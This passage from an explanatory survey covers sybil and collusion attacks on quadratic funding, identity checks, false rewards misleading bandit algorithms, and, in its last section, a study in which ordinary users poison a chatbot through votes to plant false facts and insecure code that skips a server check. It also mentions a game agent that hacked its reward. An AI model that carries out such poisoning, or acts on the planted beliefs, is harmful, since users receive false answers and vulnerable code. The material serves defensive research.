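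Charging for wallets has a limited effect. If each wallet costs *c*, the attacker gets the most votes per dollar, 1/(2√c), by putting another *c* into each one. Quadrupling the price of a wallet therefore only halves the attacker's votes per dollar.

### Limits on matching between donors

Two real people can also exploit quadratic funding. *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes two donors who each put a large sum into a fake project and later divide the proceeds. If each gives $1 million and nothing caps the matching, the sponsor adds $2 million and the donors double their money.

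The post's title refers to a remedy based on pairs of donors. The matching money is the sum, over all pairs of donors, of twice the square root of the product of their gifts. A hundred gifts of $1 form 4,950 pairs at $2 each, which gives the $9,900 above. The organisers can therefore reduce the matching for any two people who often support the same projects. If *s* is the sum of these square roots for one pair across all projects, the pair normally generates 2s in matching. With a limit *M*, it generates

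2s × M / (M + s),

which is always less than 2M.

With *M* at $100, two strangers who each give $1 to one project generate $1.98 in matching instead of $2. The pair with the fake project generates just under $200 instead of $2 million. But the limit barely reduces the matching for Dana's 100 accounts, from $9,900 to $9,802, because each pair has only $1 gifts in common.

The limit can also penalise people who agree without coordinating. A reply in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* gives the example of people who always support climate change projects. If two such strangers each gave $100 to the same ten projects, the matching from this pair would fall from $2,000 to $182. Gitcoin, which runs matching rounds for open-source projects, nevertheless reports there that it used a pairwise limit for the official results of its seventh round.

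Project owners can collude by supporting each other's projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyses the case of two owners with equal sums to invest. The table shows what each project receives if the owners, Alice and Bob, have $100 each and the matching fund has no limit.

| What they do | Alice's project | Bob's project |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives $100 to their own project | $100 | $100 |
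| Each gives $50 to both projects | $200 | $200 |
| Alice gives $50 to both, but Bob gives $100 to his own | $50 | $291 |

Bob does best by breaking the agreement, so two people need some trust or the prospect of another round. Larger groups are less fragile. If 100 owners each give $1 to every project in the group, each project receives $10,000. If only 20 keep their word, their projects still receive $400 each, four times the $100 each of them spent. The pairwise limit of $100 would cut the $10,000 to $5,050, but the scheme would remain very profitable unless the fund ran out of money.

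All of these owners could be real people with one account each. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) makes a similar point about a programme where voters cannot split their votes among wallets. Under quadratic voting, two voters who favour different projects can each increase their influence by 41% if both divide their votes equally between the two projects.

### Proving that one person has one account

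Identity checks can still prevent Dana from posing as 100 donors. *Personhood credentials* (2024) defines a personhood credential as an issuer's digital certificate that the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. A person enrols once and can then use the credential at many services, each of which can limit the number of accounts per credential. But the one-per-person limit applies only within each issuer. If a service allows one account per credential, accepts credentials from five issuers and cannot tell which ones belong to the same person, one person may be able to open five accounts.

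Issuers have tried several ways of checking people. Idena asks participants to solve tests at the same time, which meets Douceur's condition that nobody should be able to pass once and return under another name. BrightID uses a social graph and Proof of Humanity uses vouching, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025). World scans people's irises and has verified about 18 million people by its own count, a figure cited in *Clear Human Web* (2026).

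World uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a person prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof includes a number called a nullifier, which is the same every time a person uses one service but different on each service. A tipping site could reject a person's second account without being able to link that person to their accounts on other services. Users still have to trust World's devices with scans of their irises, and a single company controls enrolment.

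Government documents avoid the need for a new enrolment scheme but are not fully reliable. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that a determined fraudster may need to deceive or bribe only one official to start building a false identity. The paper expresses doubt that government identity robustly meets any of the paper's four goals for digital personhood (inclusion, equality, security and privacy). *Clear Human Web* proposes a way for a document holder to vouch for a program without revealing anything else to the site. This would improve privacy, but people without an accepted document would still be excluded.

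A scored credential combines weaker evidence, such as a phone number, an old social media account and a payment history, and requires a minimum total score. People without a passport can qualify in other ways, but newcomers with few accounts may fall short, and linking many accounts can reveal a lot about a user. An attacker will look for the cheapest combination that passes. The trade in old Farcaster accounts and the $6 accounts on Dianping suggest some of this evidence is cheap to buy.

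*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) describes a trilemma between resisting sybil attacks, protecting privacy and letting people control their own identities without a central authority. Of the methods above, vouching avoids a central office but depends on members being careful, while an iris scan makes duplicates difficult but relies on one operator.

### Rented identities

None of these checks shows who controls an account after enrolment. *Clear Human Web* reports that Idena's verified participants rented their keys to "puppeteers", who could then act as many people. The keys belonged to real, unique people, so repeating the enrolment test would not necessarily have exposed the rentals.

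Real people also sell their services openly. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examined paid tasks on the website RentAHuman, including some whose requesters were labeled as agents or bots. A listing could ask workers to use a personal account, or to reveal their identity or location as proof of the work. The study rated the burden of proof as severe in 56.2% of eligible listings. This is only indirect evidence about rented credentials, because the figure also includes demands such as physical work and repeated checks.

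How much an attacker would pay for an identity depends on the payout rule. With unlimited quadratic matching, Dana's 100 gifts of $1 bring in $9,900 of the sponsor's money, or $99 per identity. She could rent 100 real people's credentials for $50 each and still make $4,900, so a good identity check cannot compensate for a payout rule that makes each identity very valuable. Under UserProp, an extra account brings back no more than its own subscription fee, so she would have no financial reason to rent one.

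### When a platform can tolerate farmers

Identity checks may also exclude people whose work is useful. Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish (2024) studied this possibility in *Platform Building with Fake Users*, using an economic model they have since revised. Their main example is the airdrop, in which a cryptocurrency project gives tokens to accounts for completing certain tasks. Many recipients are farmers, and one analysis the paper cites estimated that nearly half of the addresses in an airdrop by the Arbitrum network belonged to people with more than one address.

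In the model, a fixed payment per account cannot control the number of farmers. Farmers stay out if the payment is less than their cost of creating an account and completing the task, and create accounts without limit if it is more. In one reported case, a participant used 487 accounts to collect $194,800 from DoorDash's referral scheme, or $400 per account.

A shared reward pool limits farming, as LooksRare's did, because each extra task lowers the payout per task. If the pool holds $1,000 and a task costs farmers 20 cents, they stop after 5,000 tasks, when the payout has fallen to 20 cents. Ordinary users for whom the task costs 80 cents don't take part, so the platform in effect pays the people with the lowest costs, without knowing who they are.

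Letting farmers in can benefit everyone if the task improves the platform, for example by adding goods to a marketplace. In Halaburda and colleagues' numerical example, the task costs ordinary users 0.80 units and farmers 0.20. If the platform excludes farmers, it cannot afford any extra work and 60% of potential users join. If it lets them in, everyone joins. The optimal access fee rises from 0.6 to 1.2, but the platform's value to users rises by more than the fee, and its profit increases from 0.36 to about 0.84.

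For the result to hold, the task must be valuable even if the person who did it never returns, and the platform must use a shared pool. Farmers must also do the work more cheaply than honest users, and well enough to justify its cost. The model covers a platform without competitors. In a 2026 conference talk, *Platform Building With Fake Consumers*, Hałaburda, Livshits and Yaish report that when two similar platforms compete, neither offers an airdrop in equilibrium.

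An ordinary user's first account may cost less than a farmer's, since the user already has it. If so, the size of the pool determines who takes part. Suppose each of 1,000 users can do a task for at most ten cents, while a farmer needs 20 cents. A pool of up to $200 attracts no farmers, because the users' claims keep the reward at or below 20 cents, but a larger pool brings farmers in.

Halaburda and colleagues exclude wash trades, sign-ups and mechanical transactions from their argument because these usually create nothing of value to other users. They say reviews might create such value, but acknowledge that a farmer's review may be worth less than a real customer's. The difference is especially large for tips, votes and ratings, which are useful to a system that learns from them only if they reflect somebody's judgement. A forum could reasonably pay farmers to write documentation but ignore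 their votes on which documentation is best.

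## How false rewards mislead a learning algorithm, and what limits the harm

Readers can only tip posts that they see, so an algorithm that ranks posts by their tips also determines which posts can earn more. A false tip therefore changes both the current total and the evidence that the algorithm collects next. Researchers study this with the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each of *T* rounds, a learner picks one of *K* options and observes a reward. The options' average rewards are unknown, so the learner has to divide its rounds between options that have done well and options it has rarely tried.

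Regret measures what the learner loses by not always picking the best option:

R = Σ (μ* − μ_chosen),

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, μ_chosen is that of the option picked in a given round, and the sum covers all rounds. If 60% of readers tip one post and 50% tip another, each reader who sees the worse post adds 0.1 to the regret. A thousand such readers cost about 100 tips.

### Two posts and 251 false tips

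Suppose a learning algorithm has shown two posts to 1,000 readers each, and the first has received 600 tips and the second 500. The second post's author then sends 251 fake readers, all of whom tip. That post now has 751 tips from 1,251 views, or 60.03%, and looks slightly better than the first. Far fewer fake readers would have been needed earlier. After ten views each, with six tips for the first post and five for the second, three would have been enough.

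A learner that always shows the post with the higher average now switches to the worse one. While the worse post is shown, the better post gets no readers and stays at 600 tips. But the worse post's lead is so small that if the next honest reader doesn't tip, its average drops to 59.98% and the learner switches back. The author needs more false tips to keep it ahead. Each extra one offsets about four honest readers, who tip only half the time, so a hundred more would keep the better post off the page for about 400 readers.

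Suppose the attacker instead sends 300 fake readers to the better post, and none of them tips. Its average falls to 600/1,300, or 46.2%. The learner then shows the worse post, whose average stays near 50% because honest readers tip it at that rate. Nobody sees the better post, so its average stays too low, and the system keeps losing about 100 tips for every 1,000 readers after the attack ends.

Most learners protect themselves against bad luck of this kind by exploring. One called ε-greedy picks an option at random in a small share of rounds, and usually explores less as time goes on. Another, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average and picks the option with the highest sum:

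average + 3σ √(ln T / n).

*n* is the number of times the learner has picked the option, and σ describes how much rewards vary. For a tip that either happens or doesn't, σ is at most 1/2. A neglected option's bonus stays the same while the others' bonuses shrink, so the learner eventually returns to it. With 100,000 rounds planned, UCB would try the better post again once the worse one had about 2,500 views, and honest readers would start to repair the better post's average. When no rewards are faked, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, and that logarithm merely doubles when *T* goes from 1,000 rounds to a million.

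### Why hiding tips is cheaper than inventing them

To defeat a learner that explores, an attacker has to act again each time the learner returns to the better option. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that this takes surprisingly little manipulation. The attacker in the paper sees which option the learner picked and what reward it earned, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pick a target option that isn't the best one in almost every round.

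An attacker who knew the true averages could lower the reward whenever the learner picked anything other than the target, by just enough to make that option look worse than the target on average. The target would then look best, so a good learner would settle on it and try the others only about log *T* times. The attacker would need to alter rewards only on those occasions. Raising the target's rewards instead would take much more tampering, because a successful attack makes the learner pick the target nearly always, and the attacker would have to alter the reward nearly every time.

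Jun and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the averages, so it estimates them from the rewards it has seen and allows a margin for chance error. They prove that the attack works against ε-greedy and UCB, and that the total change it makes to the rewards grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In one simulation, ε-greedy chose between two options whose averages differed by 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, it picked the worse option 9,994 times under attack and only six times without it. The chance of exploring in round *t* was 1/*t*, so the learner explored only about eight times after its first two rounds, and the attacker had few rewards to change. Against UCB, the attack controlled all but two of ten million rounds.

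*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total change to rewards needed to mislead UCB to the order of √(log T) over T rounds, and proves the first lower bound on that total. Jun and colleagues had already reached a similar rate for an attacker who knows in advance how long the learner will run.

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, get a similar result without changing any reward. Their attacker instead changes the learner's choice before it reaches the user. When the learner picks the better post, the user sees a poor one, and the learner counts the missing tip against the better post. Against UCB, this attack also needs only on the order of log *T* changed choices.

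These proofs assume the attacker can change a single reward by any amount, and Jun and colleagues note that bounded rewards need a new analysis. But the simple version of the attack still works for tips. If the attacker hides every tip to the better post from the start, that post's average in the learner's data is zero, and any learner with logarithmic regret will mostly stop choosing it.

Someone who breaks into the software that matches tips to posts could do this. The operator of a Nostr relay could also do it by withholding zap receipts, if the learner relied on that relay alone. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a cruder method available to outsiders, in which bots search for terms that trigger a competitor's advertisement and then don't click on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular. Fees on tips don't protect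 against this method, because bots that don't tip pay no fee.

But bots have less control than Jun and colleagues' attacker. To bring the better post's tip rate from 60% to below 50%, they would have to make up more than a sixth of its viewers. They can't choose which post the learner shows them, so they have to keep visiting. When shown the worse post, they would have to tip half the time to avoid lowering its average too. The logarithmic total counts only changed rewards, and the number of visits could grow in proportion to the site's traffic.

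### Authors who can only inflate their own posts

An author who tips his own post can't change anyone else's rewards. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies this case, using restaurants that offer discounts for good ratings as an example. Each option's owner tries to get the learner to pick it as often as possible. The owner can change the option's reward whenever the learner picks it, within a total budget.

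With a total budget of *B*, the regret of UCB, ε-greedy and a third common method, Thompson sampling, is at most on the order of

max(B, K ln T).

Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible average for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. None of the three needs modification to achieve this bound.

The example with two posts shows why the harm is limited. Turning one honest refusal into a tip adds 1 to the worse post's total. That post falls behind its rival by 0.1 per view, so the false tip makes up for the shortfall over ten views, and the learner loses 0.1 on each, or one real tip in total. If the gap were only 0.01, the false tip would make up for the shortfall over 100 views, but the learner would lose only 0.01 on each, so the total loss would still be about one real tip.

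| | Jun and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that can change | Any option's | Only an option's own, and never the best option's |
| Limit on the changes | None on any single change | A total budget *B* |
| Honest rewards | Random, with fixed averages and a known σ | The same |
| Learner | ε-greedy or UCB | ε-greedy, UCB or Thompson sampling |
| Result | A cost of order log *T* buys control of almost every round | Regret is at most of order max(B, K ln T) |

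The assumption that nobody changes the best option's rewards is needed just to rule out lowering them. The option's owner would only want to raise them, which would help the learner. Feng and colleagues' bound would still hold if a single attacker controlled all the other options and could raise or lower their rewards at will.

Under UCB, an option provably does best to spend its whole budget the first time the learner picks it, whatever the other options do. If ratings have a maximum, such as five stars, it should raise every rating to the maximum until the budget runs out. When all the options do this, regret grows in proportion to the budget, so the bound cannot be much improved.

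In a simulation of three options with average rewards of 5, 8 and 10 over 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in line with the total budget for inflating rewards. Thompson sampling did better than the other two learners. Giving the best option a budget as well made little difference, because the learner picked it so often that a few inflated rewards hardly changed its average.

The result is reassuring only if the budget is small compared with *T*. A self-tipping author may not have a fixed budget, since he gets most of each false tip back. In the first example, each extra false tip attracted about four honest readers, two of whom tipped. If each tip is $1 and the platform keeps 5%, the author loses five cents on the false tip and gains $1.90 from the real ones. He can afford to make a fifth of all views false for as long as the learner runs. *B* then grows in proportion to *T*, and the theorem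 no longer rules out the learner showing the worse post almost all the time.

Both theorems also assume that honest readers ignore false tips. If readers copy the tips they see, as on BoardGameGeek, one false tip can do more harm than the proof allows.

### Learners that allow for false rewards

Lykouris and colleagues designed a learning algorithm to handle an attacker who can change any reward, but only by a limited total amount. They define the corruption budget *C* as the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 251 false tips add at most 251 to *C*.

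In a method called active arm elimination, the learner tries all the options in turn and calculates a confidence interval for each, a range that very probably contains the option's true average reward. When one option's interval lies entirely above another's, the learner drops the lower option for good. This works well with honest rewards, but an attacker can get the best option dropped by corrupting only the first few rounds, on the order of log *T*, where *T* is the total number of rounds.

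If the operator knows a limit on *C*, the obvious remedy is to widen the intervals. After *n* tries, false rewards can have moved an average by at most C/n, so the learner adds that much to each side:

width = √(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n,

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Suppose there are two posts and 100,000 rounds, δ is 5%, and the observed averages differ by the true gap of 0.1. Without the extra term, the learner drops the worse post after about 6,400 views of each. If it allows for 500 false tips, it needs about 21,800. It pays for this caution even if nobody attacks.

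To avoid that problem, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the learner. A fast copy uses nearly all the rounds and assumes honest rewards. A slow copy, used at random in one round out of *C*, receives only a small sample of the false rewards. When *C* is 500, the slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average and, with 95% probability, at most about six. It can therefore use fairly narrow intervals. The fast copy must drop any option that the slow copy drops, so the fast copy's mistakes don't last.

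The final version needs no estimate of *C*. It runs about log₂ *T* copies, or 20 for a million rounds, and uses each half as often as the one before. The ninth gets about one round in 512, which makes it slow enough to withstand a budget of 500. When a copy drops an option, all the faster copies drop it too. The learner follows the fast copies at first, and the slower ones confirm or correct them later.

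The table gives the regret for each option other than the best, leaving out constant factors. Δ is the gap between that option's average reward and the best option's, and *L* is log(KT/δ).

| Version | Must know *C* | Regret if all rewards are honest | Regret with a corruption budget of *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider intervals | Yes | (L + C) / Δ | (L + C) / Δ |
| Fast and slow copies | Yes | L / Δ | K × C × L² / Δ |
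| Many copies | No | L × log T / Δ | L × (K × C × L + log T) / Δ |

Dividing by Δ makes the last two bounds weak when options are similar. With a gap of 0.1 and 500 units of corruption, C/Δ is 5,000. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed this factor. In their bound, which Feng and colleagues quote, corruption adds a term of K × C to the regret the learner would have had anyway. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), an additive term of this kind has become the standard benchmark.

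No learning algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to *C*. Lykouris and colleagues give an example in which one option's true reward is always 1 and the other's is always 0. An attacker makes the two look identical for the first *C* rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses about *C*/2 in real rewards.

The main lower bound concerns learners that do well when all rewards are genuine. To keep its regret logarithmic, such a learner must rarely try an option that looks worse, so it goes through long periods in which it hardly checks that option. The attacker corrupts the rounds before one of these periods to make the best option look worse. The learner then loses an amount proportional to *C* before it gathers enough evidence to notice. Checking more often would let it recover sooner but would waste more rounds when nobody was attacking.

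An attacker can mislead a learning algorithm by narrowing the gap between two options without reversing their order. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses such an attacker in a proof. With 10,000 rounds and a true gap of 0.1, the attacker shifts each option's reward by about 0.049 per round, which leaves a gap of 0.0025. The same option is still the best, but chance variation over 10,000 rounds can easily hide a difference that small. The corruption adds up to about 490 units.

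### Attackers who see the learner's choice

The guarantee for the layered learner assumes a weak adversary, meaning an attacker who sets the false rewards before the learner makes its random choice. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) uses the same assumption to extend the layered method to a continuous range of options, such as prices, where similar options have similar rewards. But a fake reader sees which post is on the page before deciding whether to tip, so a strong adversary, who acts after seeing the learner's choice, is more realistic for tips and votes.

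A strong adversary can exploit the way some learners correct for rarely chosen options. If a learner shows a post in only 1% of rounds, it may multiply that post's rewards by 100 to estimate what the post would have earned in all of them. A false tip in one of those rounds counts as 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) presents a learner whose estimates don't depend on this multiplication. It covers linear bandits, in which the learner describes each option by *d* features, such as a post's topic and length, and assumes that rewards depend on a weighted sum of them. For *K* options, its regret is on the order of

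√(dT log K) + dC,

ignoring other logarithmic factors. The term dC matches the known lower bound, so even the best learner can lose *d* times the budget. With 20 features and a budget of 500, that is on the order of 10,000. The result requires the operator to know *C*.

Recommenders also use information about the reader, known as context. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) counts corrupted rounds rather than measuring the size of each change, and lets the attacker invent the context as well as the reward. This fits sybil accounts well, because both the reader's profile and the tip are fake. But the attacker must choose the rounds in advance, and the learner again uses *C* in its settings.

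False rewards can do more harm where honest ones are rare. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound for an attacker who pays one unit for each reward replaced. If a true reward occurs with probability *p*, at most 1/4, the attacker can cause an expected regret of at least

(9/512) × C / [p(1 − p)].

With a budget of 100, that is about 9 when a quarter of rounds earn a reward and about 178 when 1% do. The attacker uses the budget only when there is a reward to replace, so the same budget lasts for many more rounds when rewards are rare. The proof assumes the learner loses 1/2 − p in each of these rounds, so the figures don't transfer directly to a chatbot whose best answers also rarely get a heart. But the reasoning applies to any system where a single missing signal looks like ordinary silence.

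Most of this work also assumes that extreme rewards are very unlikely, as *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* points out. Tip amounts may not fit this assumption, because an occasional tip can be thousands of times the usual size. A learner that records only whether someone tipped avoids the problem, but loses the information in the amount and encourages attackers to send many tiny tips.

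None of the theorems gives the size of *C*. A trust network such as SumUp could put an upper limit on it, but without such a limit, *C* may be too large for any of the bounds to help. If half of all rewards are false, *C* grows in proportion to *T*, and a bound of order *C* allows the learner to be wrong almost all the time.

### Sources that report on themselves

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models a learner that moves between situations, or states. Each state has a true reward, but the learner receives only an observed reward. The paper does not assume a budget, so the observed reward may be wrong every time. In one example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. In another, an imaginary house robot's reward sensor short-circuits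 in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half of the highest worst-case regret that any learner could have. The proof pairs each possible world with one where the true rewards are reversed but the observed rewards are the same. Suppose the learner sees high rewards for post A and low ones for post B. In one world, these signals are accurate. In the other, B is the good post and the corruption reverses every signal. The learner behaves identically in both because it sees the same signals. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total rewards in the two worlds add up to exactly one per round, so it can only do better in one world by doing equally worse in the other.

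Everitt and colleagues say their first result is hardly surprising, because a learner can't learn anything from observations with no known connection to the truth. Their second result is more troubling. Even when only a few states are corrupt, many states have high rewards and the learner can move about freely, it can do almost as badly as possible. This is true even of a learner that knows about corruption and tries to maximise the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average loss per round can approach 0.99 out of a possible 1.

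The learner fails because its only information about each state comes from that state, so no other observation contradicts a falsely high reward from a corrupt one. Similarly, the receipts for tips to a self-hosted Nostr author's posts all come from his own server. Collecting more receipts from that server would only make a learner more confident.

Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy called decoupled feedback, which lets the learner get information about a state from outside that state. Suppose two sources each report on two posts, at most one source is corrupt, and both say that the first post is bad and the second good. The reports must be true, because both sources would have to be corrupt to agree on a false one. If each post reported only on itself, the learner couldn't tell whether both reports were true, only the first was false, or only the second was false.

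In general, let *q* be the largest number of corrupt sources. The learner can discover the true reward of every state if, for each one, it has either

- a report from a source that it knows to be safe, or
- reports from more than 2q sources, so that the honest ones always form a majority.

If at most three sources are corrupt, seven reports on each state are enough to identify the true rewards. The learner's average regret per round can then fall towards zero.

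However, the majority rule requires honest sources to agree exactly, and real readers have different tastes. The limit *q* must also include every source the attacker controls. If one person can open any number of accounts, no fixed number of reports is enough, just as a median of ratings fails once false ratings outnumber honest ones.

Everitt and colleagues mention occasional careful evaluations by a person as a safe source of feedback, and these don't depend on counting accounts. A platform could pay known reviewers to judge a random sample of posts. This would be slow when posts are similarly popular, because the platform would need roughly 400 independent judgements of each post to distinguish reliably between one that 60% of people like and one that 50% like. It would need far fewer to expose a worthless post with thousands of purchased tips.

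When there is no independent source, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. If 1,000 posts have good scores and ten of the scores are false, a random choice picks a false one 1% of the time. A learner that always takes the top score would pick a false one every time if a post's owner had forged the maximum score. The method depends on good posts greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, and it chooses somewhat worse posts when every score is genuine.

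### Raters who earn influence by being right

A recommender can also check an item's earlier raters against later readers' reactions. Resnick and Sami proposed a way to do this in *The influence limiter* (2007) and summarised it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). Each rater can change a prediction only by a limited amount, which grows if the rater's earlier changes improved predictions.

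Suppose the system is predicting whether Alice will like certain posts, and the operator wants to limit the damage from 100 fake accounts to one unit of prediction error. Each new rater starts with an allowance of 1/100, or 0.01. In a simplified version, where the error is the distance between the prediction and what Alice decides, it works like this:

1. The system gives a post a 50% chance that Alice will like it.
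2. Dana, a new rater, praises the post. Her rating would normally raise the prediction to 80%, but her allowance lets it rise only to 51%.
3. If Alice likes the post, Dana has reduced the error from 0.50 to 0.49, and her allowance grows to 0.02.
4. If Alice dislikes it, Dana has increased the error by 0.01, and her allowance is gone.

If Dana is right every time, her allowance can double with each rating, and after five ratings she can move a prediction the full 30 points. A rater who repeats what the prediction already reflects doesn't change it and so earns nothing. On Stacker News, other tippers decide which early tips were good, and some of those tippers may be the attacker's accounts. In this system, Alice decides which ratings were good, and the influence Dana earns applies only to Alice's recommendations.

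In general, each rater starts with c/n of influence, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and *c* is the total damage the operator will accept. A rater can never do more harm than the good they have already done plus c/n. Together, *n* fake accounts can therefore do at most *c* in net damage, no matter how few honest raters there are. An attacker may build up influence with honest ratings and then misuse it, but only after improving other predictions by nearly as much. However, because the limit treats all errors alike, an attacker could gain influence on posts that nobody cares about and use it on one that matters.

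This defense also makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers say at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n/c). If the system had to withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, Dana would start with 0.0001 and need 12 correct ratings in a row, instead of five, before she could move the prediction by 30 points. Real raters are sometimes wrong, so they would take longer.

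Other designs can't do much better. Any system that keeps the damage from *n* fake accounts below *c* must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(*n*/*c*) from each honest rater. The proof considers attackers who rate at random. For the first few ratings, a lucky guesser looks the same as a knowledgeable newcomer, so a system that restrains one must restrain the other. If attackers could create unlimited fake accounts, a robust system would have to ignore everyone. The limiter therefore works only if something else keeps accounts scarce.

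Resnick and Sami measure only the immediate effect of a rating. Many recommenders match people with similar tastes, and an attacker who knows the formula could post ratings that do little harm now but distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this attack more dangerous in recommenders than in prediction markets, where similar tricks are possible but difficult, and they leave it as an open problem.

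The limiter also depends on Alice's own verdict, and she is unlikely to give one on a post that she never sees. Dana loses influence if Alice opens a bad post that Dana praised, but Alice may never find out that Dana was wrong about a good post pushed down the page. Resnick and Sami list correcting such selection bias among the questions for future work. A platform could reduce this bias by occasionally showing readers posts with low predictions, but readers would then see more bad posts.

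## Generative models trained on public votes

Training a language model on votes changes how it generates answers, so a false vote on one answer can also affect its answers to other questions. A bandit algorithm, by contrast, chooses from a list of existing options, so false rewards can only change which ones it picks.

### Training on thumbs and choices

Meta trained a separate model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward. Two other methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), train the chatbot on the votes without a separate model. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, one of which a person preferred, while KTO uses single answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

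Both methods compare the model in training with a frozen copy of what it was before. For each answer, they calculate

r = log (new probability of the answer / old probability).

If training doubles the probability of an answer, *r* is 0.69. If training halves it, *r* is −0.69. DPO tries to make *r* higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, by minimising

−log σ(β × (r_preferred − r_rejected)),

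where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model has to stay to the copy. KTO minimises

1 − σ(β × (r − z)) for an answer with a thumbs-up, and
1 − σ(β × (z − r)) for one with a thumbs-down.

Here *z* measures how far the model has moved from the copy overall. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Neither formula takes into account whether an answer is true or who voted for it.

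### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could teach a model false facts by voting. Many researchers have assumed that this kind of training changes a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge. The attacker in the paper can write prompts and vote on the answers, like any other user, but can't edit the answers or the training data.

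According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), attacks that corrupt training data usually depend on a trigger, such as an unusual word. The model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The attacker described by Hillel and colleagues instead wants the model to give false answers to ordinary questions from people who know nothing about the attack.

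The attacker can upvote a false answer only after the model writes one. But if a prompt makes the model write it every time, the vote barely changes the model, because the answer is already as likely as it can be. The attacker therefore looks for prompts that make the model about equally likely to give the true answer and the false one, then upvotes the false one. The prompts should also resemble the question other people will ask, so that the change carries over to it.

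Such prompts are easy to find. They produced the false answer 43% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B. The last two are small models that anyone can download and train.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned to reward the false answer, and 1,800 came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. A script assembled the poisoned examples to imitate an attacker's chat history, so nobody cast these votes through a real chat service.

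The researchers first tested an attacker with direct access to the training data. When this attacker poisoned 10% of the data, the model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. KTO can therefore change what a model presents as fact. The table shows what the ordinary user achieved with the same number of poisoned examples.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple choice | Open questions |
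|---|---|---|
| Belief in a fictional animal | From 5% to 51%, or 65% with the target question added to the prompts | The model kept to its original answers |
| Belief in false financial news | From 34% to 80.7% | The model kept to its original answers |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The missing security check would confirm the identity of the server that a program connects to. Without it, someone between the two could read or change the data.

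The model's general ability hardly changed. In the test with direct access, its score on a short exam covering many subjects fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A company that ran only such an exam after each round of training would not notice the attack.

### Why the open questions matter more

Each multiple-choice question about the animal had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. At 51%, the model after the attack no longer preferred the right answer, but it had no clear preference for the wrong one either. The 65% is somewhat better evidence of a false belief, and the 80.7% for financial news is stronger, though the model already chose the false news a third of the time before the attack.

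The attack on facts largely failed on open questions, which are what people mostly ask chatbots. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time, whereas an attacker with direct access had reached 93% with 200 examples.

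The two kinds of test are hard to compare exactly because the researchers used different training settings. For the open questions, they made each adjustment to the model a fifth as large and went through the data three times instead of once, because stronger training made the model break down.

The insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something that contradicts what it has learned. If so, votes are more dangerous when they reinforce a harmful tendency the model already has. A coding assistant's training data may include thousands of programs that skip the security check, but it contains nothing about the fictional animal.

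The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The model chose the false answer in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open answers. It is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either is far below the results with KTO. The researchers call the results with the two methods comparable and conclude that the vulnerability is not specific to one method, but the choice of method appears to make a large difference in their results.

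### The number of false votes and their share

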